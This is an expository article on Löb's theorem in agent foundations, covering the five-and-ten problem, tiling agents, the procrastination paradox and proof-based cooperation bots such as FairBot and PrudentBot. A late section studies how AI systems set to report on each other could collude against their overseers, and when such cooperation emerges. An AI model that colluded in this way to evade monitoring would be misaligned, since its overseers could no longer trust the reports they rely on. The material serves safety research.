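Randomness gives only limited help. Moser and colleagues consider a gate that flips coins and errs with probability at most 1/3 on each candidate. Such a gate cannot exist, because an ordinary program could simulate every possible sequence of flips, calculate the exact probability of acceptance and round it to 0 or 1. That program would be a perfect gate without coins, which is impossible. The same argument applies to any fixed error bound below one half. Against a contrary program, a predictor can guarantee being right only half the time.

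Two constructions arrive at that probability of ½ in a principled way. A *reflective oracle*, introduced by Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano in 2015, answers whether a program outputs 1 with probability above q, even if the program consults the oracle. It may answer at random when the probability is exactly q. A program that asks this about itself with q = ½ and does the opposite therefore outputs 1 exactly half the time, without contradiction. No program can compute such an oracle, but *logical induction*, introduced by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues in 2016, is computable. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes it as a method that sets daily prices on arithmetical sentences so that no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit. For each n, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence equivalent to "the price of this sentence on day n is below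 ½", and the sentence's price on day n approaches ½ as n grows.

### The five-and-ten problem

Self-knowledge can also mislead an agent whose every belief is true. Abram Demski and Garrabrant give an example in *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about. An agent A can take $5 or $10. Its payoff U is 5 if it takes the five and 10 if it takes the ten, and it knows the source code of both A and U. To decide, it searches for proofs in PA of sentences of the form

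(A = 5 → U = x) ∧ (A = 10 → U = y).

If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Let P be the sentence (A = 5 → U = 5) ∧ (A = 10 → U = 0).

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent then finds a proof with x greater than y, and takes the five.
2. So U = 5, and the first half of P is true. The second half is true because A = 10 is false.
3. PA can carry out steps 1 and 2, so PA proves □P → P.
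4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.

The agent finds the proof and takes $5. (The derivation assumes an unlimited search. With a time limit, a bounded form of Löb's theorem gives the same result once the limit is long enough.)

P is true, so PA proves nothing false here. The conditional "A = 10 → U = 0" is false only if A is 10 and U is not 0, so it is true whenever the agent takes the five. The flaw is in the agent's design, which treats the conditional as a statement of what *would* happen if the agent took the ten.

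One repair is a rule that researchers call "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing payoffs, the agent searches for a proof that it will not take the ten, and takes the ten if it finds one. If it finds none, it does the same for the five. Suppose PA proved that A = 10 → U = 0. PA also proves that A = 10 → U = 10, so it would prove A ≠ 10. The agent would find this proof and take the ten. PA can verify this by calculation, so it would also prove A = 10 and be inconsistent. If PA is consistent, the misleading proof therefore does not exist, and the agent takes the ten.

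The rule turns the agent into a contrary program whose predictor is PA. If PA is consistent, it never proves that the agent avoids a particular action, so the rule is never triggered. The drawback is that the agent cannot prove which action it will take before it chooses. If the searches are limited, the search for such proofs must also be long enough to find any that follow from the later comparison. The rule blocks a bad answer to "what if I took the ten?", but it does not define a good answer in general.

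### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that acts on proofs may also have to decide whether to build another agent or rewrite itself into one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff took up this question in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, which describes "tiling" agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the design repeats like a tile.

Suppose an agent takes an action only if its theory T proves the action safe, and it is considering building a successor with the same rule and the same T. To build the successor, the agent needs a proof in T that whatever the successor does is safe.

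1. From the successor's code, T proves that if the successor does b, then □(b is safe).
2. To conclude that b is safe, T needs □(b is safe) → b is safe.
3. By Löb's theorem, T proves that conditional only if it already proves that b is safe.

So the agent could approve the successor by this route only if T proved every available action safe, and then the successor's checking would be pointless. This problem is called the *Löbian obstacle*. For an action that T proves *unsafe*, the conditional in step 2 amounts to the consistency of T, which a consistent T cannot prove, by the second incompleteness theorem.

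The agent could avoid step 2 if it knew exactly what the successor would do and checked each action itself. But a more capable successor is usually built to make decisions that the agent can't. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required that trust not depend on predicting the successor's actions, which they called the Vingean principle.

The obstacle also appears when agents compare expected payoffs. Fallenstein and Soares's *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* describes an agent with a safe default policy and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent follows a suggestion only if given a proof that it is at least as good as the default. To approve a successor with the same design and theory, the agent would have to prove that the successor's default is the worst possible policy.

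Fallenstein and Soares find the same problem in Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program designed to rewrite any part of itself once it proves the rewrite beneficial. Doing nothing counts as a rewrite into an identical machine, so the machine has to compare every proposal with its own future behaviour. It can't prove that its theory is consistent, and a machine with an inconsistent theory might approve anything, including, by luck, the best possible policy. So it can't prove that a proposal is better than staying as it is. Moser and colleagues call a rule that accepts only provably beneficial rewrites sound by construction, and say that it must miss infinitely many real improvements. Both claims hold if the proof system is sound, and Fallenstein and Soares show that the missed improvements include some of the most obvious ones.

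The simplest way around the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be a standard theory such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom □P → P for every sentence P, where □ means provability in T₀. Each later theory adds the same axioms to the theory before it, with □ now meaning provability in that earlier theory. An agent using T₇ can approve a successor using T₆, which can approve one using T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and cannot approve another successor by this argument.

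Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each theory trusts the next, so an agent can keep rewriting itself indefinitely. The trust covers only statements of the form "for every ℓ, ψ(ℓ)", where a calculation settles each case. This form includes "at no time does the system cause a disaster" if the environment is computable, but not "at some time the system finishes the job".

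### Too much trust

A goal of the second kind shows why one shouldn't simply add the missing trust as an axiom. In Fallenstein and Soares's *procrastination paradox*, an agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait until the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that waiting is still fine. If such a proof is always correct, the button gets pressed either way, so waiting now is fine. The same argument applies at every step, so the agent never presses the button.

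By Löb's theorem, a theory with that much trust in itself is inconsistent, but the informal argument for the bad decision needs only trust in the successor's reasoning, not an inconsistent theory. A probabilistic system that Christiano and colleagues designed in 2013 to get around the Löbian obstacle runs into almost the same paradox. An agent that uses plain ZFC presses the button because it can't complete the argument. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the obstacle is how ZFC avoids the paradox, and that a good solution to one must not bring back the other.

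A proposal from 2025 can be tested against this. In *Working through a small tiling result*, James Payor considers programs that answer two questions, whether they want chocolate and whether they accept a given program as successor. Every program in a chain of successors should take the chocolate. A program that accepts Y only on proof that all chains from Y take the chocolate cannot accept itself, for the reason given above. Payor changes the criterion:

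X is *good* if and only if X takes the chocolate and, for every Y that X accepts, □(Y is good).

Because "good" recurs in its own definition only inside □, the uniform form of the diagonal lemma supplies a formula for it. Now suppose a program takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when it is provable that Y is good. By construction, every Y it accepts is provably good. PA proves this immediately, so the program is itself provably good and accepts itself.

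The parent concludes only that proofs of its later descendants' goodness will exist, not that those descendants take the chocolate. Someone who trusts PA from outside has to make that last inference. The criterion also rejects a program that accepts Y on a proof that Y's goodness is provable, although this program is just as safe if PA is sound. Payor calls the fix brittle.

It also depends on the goal. For the button, the matching criterion would be that X is good if and only if X presses now or hands over to some Y with □(Y is good). If X never presses and always hands over to itself, then "X is good" is equivalent to □(X is good), so it is a Henkin sentence. PA proves this sentence by Löb's theorem, and so certifies a program that never presses the button.

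### Whether agents need such proofs

An agent that turns down every successor it cannot prove safe will turn down even an exact copy of itself, although the copy's safety rests on the same reasons that the designers had for trusting the original. Unprovability is therefore a more serious problem for safety proofs than for ordinary mathematics, where undecidable statements rarely get in the way. The agent would lose little if it turned down only unusual successors and enough other safe ones remained.

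A better objection is that the agent demands too much by requiring trust in proofs of every length. For any fixed n, PA does prove that if P has a proof shorter than n, then P. The proof checks the finitely many candidates, as in Rosser's argument. An agent can therefore trust a successor that relies only on short proofs. But checking every candidate takes a proof far longer than n, so by this method the parent needs a higher limit on proof length than its successor, and the limit falls with each generation, just as the theories got weaker.

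Engineers mostly rely on tests instead of proofs, and tests can fail for a reason unrelated to self-reference. Moser and colleagues construct a sequence of programs facing ten tasks, with a time limit on each. The first program solves all ten, but too slowly for any to count. Each successor solves one more task within the limit and can no longer solve another at all. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve given enough time has fallen from 10 to 5. A gate that checks the measured score without error accepts every update. Occasional tests with a longer limit would reveal the loss.

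The other alternative is probabilistic reasoning, to which Löb's theorem does not carry over, as Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this observation to prove tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. These agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action one would have wanted to commit to before learning one's situation. If such an agent chooses its whole policy at once, the result is nearly immediate, because when payoffs depend only on outward behaviour, every self-modifying policy has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without self-modification. But the agent then makes only one choice, so it never has to trust a later decision.

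An agent that chooses one action at a time has to trust its later choices, and it can fail to coordinate with them. Suppose it gets $10 for pressing a green button twice, $5 for pressing a red one twice and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red now. Demski and colleagues assume that such failures don't occur and prove that the agent then never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent doesn't need to know which actions it will take later, only that it will choose them by the same decision rule.

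The proof requires other assumptions to achieve this. A self-modification may change only one later response and may not set off further modifications. The agent's estimate of how well its later choice will turn out must also be at least as high as if it already knew the best choice. The paper compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. Löb's theorem is no longer an obstacle, but the proof now assumes much of the self-trust that a proof-based agent could not derive. The hope is to replace this assumption with logical induction, but a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything.

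A later note, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, relaxes the premise for agents that learn. If the agent's estimate falls short by ε, self-modification can look better by at most ε. Under further assumptions about learning and the structure of the payoffs, the *average* shortfall tends to zero over time. The agent can still prefer to modify itself on rare occasions, though, and one permanent modification is enough to end the pattern. Learning does not obviously help with this because, as Demski and colleagues point out, an agent cannot observe the full consequences of a permanent change in any finite time.

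## Programs that cooperate by proving things about each other

Löb's theorem prevents an agent from approving a successor that uses the same proof system, but it can help two agents playing a game against each other. The standard example is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses these payoffs: both players get 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does. Players who care only about their own payoff therefore both defect, although both would do better if both cooperated.

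Now let each player submit a program that reads the other program's source code before it acts. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Two programs that always defect still form an equilibrium. Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced the concept in 2004, described one with a better outcome. His program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. It obtains its own code the way a quine does. Two copies cooperate and get 2 each. If a player submits any other program, the opponent's copy defects and that player gets at most 0. However, an extra space in one copy makes both programs defect.

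### FairBot

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues replaced the comparison of texts with a search for proofs. Their program FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. They treat programs as arithmetical formulas, so a search that never ends counts as defection. Since PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

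It is less clear what two FairBots do, since each seems to wait for a proof about the other. Let A say that the first cooperates with the second, and B that the second cooperates with the first. The two programs may be in different programming languages. PA proves each of these lines:

1. □B → A and □A → B, from the programs' code.
2. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of both statements gives a proof of each.
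3. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from 1 and 2.
4. A ∧ B, from 3 by Löb's theorem.

So both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev. A player who replaces one FairBot with another program gets at most 2, because the remaining FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it. Two FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium.

If the copies are identical, the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" is equivalent to its own provability, which makes it a Henkin sentence. The outcome depends on which action requires a proof, even though mutual defection looks just as coherent as mutual cooperation. By the same argument, a program that *defects* if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects will defect against its own copy.

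The two FairBots can even use theories that contradict each other. One that searches for proofs in PA + Con(PA) cooperates with one that searches in PA + ¬Con(PA), since both theories contain PA and the argument uses only PA. However, the second FairBot's false axiom lets some opponents exploit it. An opponent that cooperates if and only if PA proves 0 = 1 always defects, but PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that it cooperates, so the second FairBot cooperates and gets −1.

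### Solving for the outcome

Provability logic, or GL, provides a general method for analysing more complicated programs without finding a new proof for each match. Its formulas contain letters p, q, …, the constants ⊤ (true) and ⊥ (a contradiction), the usual connectives and □. Its rules are those of propositional logic together with D1, D2 and Löb's theorem in the form □(□p → p) → □p. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the formula's letters with arithmetical sentences.

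*De Jongh–Sambin theorem.* Suppose p occurs in A(p) only inside □. Then there is a formula H, containing only letters of A(p) other than p, such that GL proves H ↔ A(H). Any two solutions of p ↔ A(p) are provably equivalent.

The diagonal lemma also supplies a solution, but one that describes its own code. This theorem replaces it with a formula that has no self-reference:

| Equation | Solution |
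|---|---|
| p ↔ □p (Henkin) | ⊤ |
| p ↔ ¬□p (Gödel) | ¬□⊥, the consistency of PA |
| p ↔ (□p → q) (Löb) | □q → q |

The condition on p is essential, because every sentence solves p ↔ p and none solves p ↔ ¬p. Uniqueness also fails for properties that □ cannot express, such as "is even". Some fixed points of that property are theorems and some are refutable.

A *modal agent* is a program whose action is determined by such a formula. The formula may mention what the opponent does against the agent itself and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents, but only inside □. FairBot is a modal agent, but Tennenholtz's program is not, because it distinguishes between opponents that always behave alike. A match between two modal agents gives two equations, and substituting one into the other leaves a single equation in p. Once the matches with the simpler agents are solved, the solution to this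 equation contains no letters.

A table of truth values then gives the outcome. Its columns are numbered 0, 1, 2, …, and □P counts as true in column n if P is true in every earlier column. In column 0 every □P is true, since no column comes earlier. A formula □P can change only once, from true to false, so all values settle after finitely many columns. Column 0 describes what would happen if PA were inconsistent, column 1 what would happen if PA were consistent but PA + Con(PA) were not, and so on. All these theories are in fact consistent, so only the settled values describe the actual match. A finite calculation therefore decides every match between modal agents, and Barasz and colleagues checked their results with a program that does this.

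### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this with a second test. It cooperates if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and PA + Con(PA) proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

The second test needs the stronger theory because FairBot's defection against DefectBot depends on there being no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, but concluding that PA has no proof of the opposite also requires assuming that PA is consistent. In symbols, "FairBot cooperates with DefectBot" is equivalent to □⊥, which PA + Con(PA) refutes in one line but PA cannot refute.

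Let a say that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot, and b that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot. Then

a ↔ □b ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥) and b ↔ □a.

The second conjunct holds trivially, so a ↔ □b, and the two programs cooperate just as two FairBots do. If PrudentBot used plain PA for both tests, the second conjunct would be □¬□⊥, which says that PA proves its own consistency. The calculation then comes out differently:

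| Action | Column 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |
| PA-only PrudentBot against FairBot | C | D | D | D |
| FairBot against PA-only PrudentBot | C | C | D | D |

A modal agent needs some test involving a third program if it is to provably cooperate with FairBot and still defect against CooperateBot. Suppose the agent checks only how its opponent acts towards it, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with the agent. PA proves the same of CooperateBot, so the agent has the same information about both opponents and must cooperate with both.

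No program, including PrudentBot, is the best against every opponent, because for any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with everything except X.

### Payor's lemma

James Payor, whose criterion for successors appeared above, found another route to cooperation.

*Payor's lemma.* If PA proves □(□E → E) → E, then PA proves E.

1. E → (□E → E), by logic.
2. □E → □(□E → E), from 1 by D1 and D2.
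3. □E → E, from 2 and the hypothesis.
4. □(□E → E), from 3 by D1.
5. E, from 4 and the hypothesis.

Let E be the statement that every program in a group cooperates, and let each program cooperate if and only if PA proves □E → E. PA can prove □E → E from the programs' code, so they all cooperate, however many there are.

The proof uses neither D3 nor the diagonal lemma. The only remaining self-reference is in the programs, because E describes programs that refer to E. The lemma just proved does not cover FairBot, whose code gives only □E → E, so deriving E requires Löb's theorem. With unlimited searches the two designs behave the same way, because PA proves □(□E → E) equivalent to □E, but with limited searches they can differ.

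### Limited proof budgets

A program that has to produce an answer needs a limit on its search. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is FairBot with a proof budget k. Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k symbols". Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion*, published a version of Löb's theorem for such searches, which had first circulated as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). In the form that matters here, it concerns a proof system S that extends PA:

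*Bounded Löb theorem.* If S proves □ₖP(k) → P(k) for all k above some number, then for every sufficiently large k, P(k) has a proof of at most k symbols.

Let P(k) be the statement that DupocBot with budget k cooperates with its copy. The hypothesis follows directly from the code, so for large k both copies find a proof of P(k) and cooperate.

For large k, the proof fits within the budget even though it has to describe a search of length k. One general proof covers every k, and applying it to a particular k only requires writing k in binary, which takes about log k symbols. The lengths of the proofs in Löb's argument therefore grow like a power of log k. S must also certify some of these proofs, as D1 and D3 require. Critch assumed that certifying a proof of length ℓ takes a number of symbols proportional to ℓ, but the argument would also work with any fixed power of ℓ, since a power of log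 k eventually falls below k.

Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, objected that "sufficiently large" might refer to a non-standard number, which exists only in unusual models of PA and which no real search could reach. This cannot happen, because the theorem's threshold is an ordinary number with a numeral, chosen outside the system. That number could still be far too large for any computer.

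In July 2026, an AI model that Levine had asked to audit a list of open problems found a more serious problem, a gap in Critch's published proof, and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis the same month. Levine does not describe the gap, but asks in a related problem for a proof of the "internal domination" that the theorem requires, followed by the "repaired" cooperation argument. The missing condition was therefore probably that S must *prove* the inequalities between growth rates that the argument uses, whereas Critch had only ensured they were true.

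The result no longer depends on such assumptions for at least one system. Duclaux and colleagues specified S completely, as PA with two extra symbols for the actions, and proved the bounded Löb theorem for it in Lean. AI agents wrote most of the project's roughly 159,000 lines, which also work out matches between particular programs. About 96,000 of the lines prove that S can certify its own proofs with proofs of bounded length. The bound is a polynomial of degree 16, whereas Critch's is linear.

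This shows that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value. As a rough example, (log₂ k)¹⁶ stays above k until k passes about 2¹⁰⁸, or 3 × 10³², so an argument with this bound doesn't cover any budget anyone could use. The true threshold may be much smaller. Levine asks what it is and, more generally, how long the shortest proof of P can be when □P → P has a k-symbol proof. As a first step, Levine suggests running the search in a weak system and recording the smallest k at which two given programs cooperate.

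### Searches that fail

The Lean project covers twelve programs and decides 69 of their 78 pairings, counting each program's match with itself. One of these results settles the match between DupocBot and CupodBot, which had been open since 2022. CupodBot *cooperates* unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. The axioms of S treat the symbols for C and D alike, so exchanging them throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. The exchange also turns each program into the other, and the statement one tries to prove into the statement the other tries to prove. Either both searches therefore succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had found a proof that it cooperates, which is impossible because S is sound. So both searches fail, and DupocBot defects while CupodBot cooperates, whatever the budget.

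DIMCID defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. For large k it defects against every opponent, although it was published as an example of a program that would cooperate with CooperateBot. Let p be the statement that DIMCID defects and q the statement that its opponent defects. DIMCID tries to prove ¬p → q, which is equivalent to p ∨ q, so p ↔ □ₖ(p ∨ q). A proof of p yields a proof of p ∨ q, and therefore makes p true. By the bounded Löb theorem, p holds for large k whatever q is.

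The nine undecided pairings all depend on how hard it is to prove that a search has failed. Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that such a proof can be longer than the search's own length limit. When AntiBot plays a copy of itself, it searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. A successful search would make a provable sentence false, so the search fails and AntiBot defects. If S could always prove within k symbols that a k-symbol search had failed, it would have a short proof that AntiBot defects, and the search would have succeeded. The sentence "AntiBot defects" is thus a Gödel sentence for proofs of limited length. S proves it, but only with more than k symbols.

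The general question is how many symbols S needs to prove that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that S needs at least n^ε symbols for some ε > 0. It is not known whether about n symbols are enough, but showing that the search succeeds in any of the nine pairings would answer this.

PrudentBot's behavior depends on the same question. With unlimited searches, it could use PA + Con(PA) to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. A version with a single budget k for both tests has to fit a similar consistency proof into k symbols. If it can, it cooperates with DupocBot and with its own copy; otherwise, all of them defect. Barasz and colleagues expected bounded versions of their agents to work "with the right parameters", and the obvious parameter to try changing is the budget for the DefectBot test, by making it larger.

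A larger budget can harm programs built on Payor's lemma. Suppose such a program plays DefectBot and looks for a proof of □ₖE → E. Since E is false, the program can prove the implication by showing that E has no proof of k symbols. With a large enough budget, it will find such a proof and cooperate with a program that always defects.

### Simulation and collusion

A program can also predict its opponent by running it. Two programs that did only this would simulate each other forever, so Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019 that each should cooperate outright with a small probability ε and otherwise copy what the simulated opponent does. Two such programs always cooperate, because every chain of simulations ends with one that cooperates outright. With ε = 0.05, a chain has 20 programs on average. DefectBot gains a little, since the program cooperates with it 5% of the time. But against an opponent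 that cooperates with probability p, the program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. With the payoffs above, the opponent therefore does best by always cooperating whenever ε is below ⅔. Levine reports that proponents find simulation more robust than Löb's theorem and "less mind-bending". Simulation also needs no proof about the opponent's code, which matters for neural networks because running one is routine but proving theorems about its behaviour is not.

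The people who deploy programs do not always want them to cooperate. Some proposals for overseeing AI systems have one system report on another. If each system gains by reporting, but both do better when neither reports, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation means colluding against their overseers. Duclaux and colleagues therefore studied how much programs must know about each other to cooperate. In their experiments, each program receives only a signal giving the probabilities that it faces each of eight programs. It cooperates if it is confident enough that its opponent is one it would cooperate with. When the programs required 80% confidence and the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent, every equilibrium was mutual defection. When the signal removed 48%, all simulated populations evolved to full cooperation.

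Those figures are for a particular library of eight short programs, but a theorem in the same paper is more general. If each player can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently, program equilibria without randomisation can only produce the outcomes of the original game's equilibria, which here means mutual defection. This might apply even to two neural networks that read each other's weights, if neither can work out from the weights what the other will do.

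The researchers also did not run DupocBot's search, which is finite but impractically long, but instead proved what its result would be. Barasz and colleagues had already listed perfectly reliable exchange of source code and intractably long computations among the set-up's artificial features, and wrote that their theorems show only that this kind of decision-making is possible. Duclaux and colleagues expect methods for interpreting neural networks to narrow the gap between the set-up and practice, but they did not test any language models.
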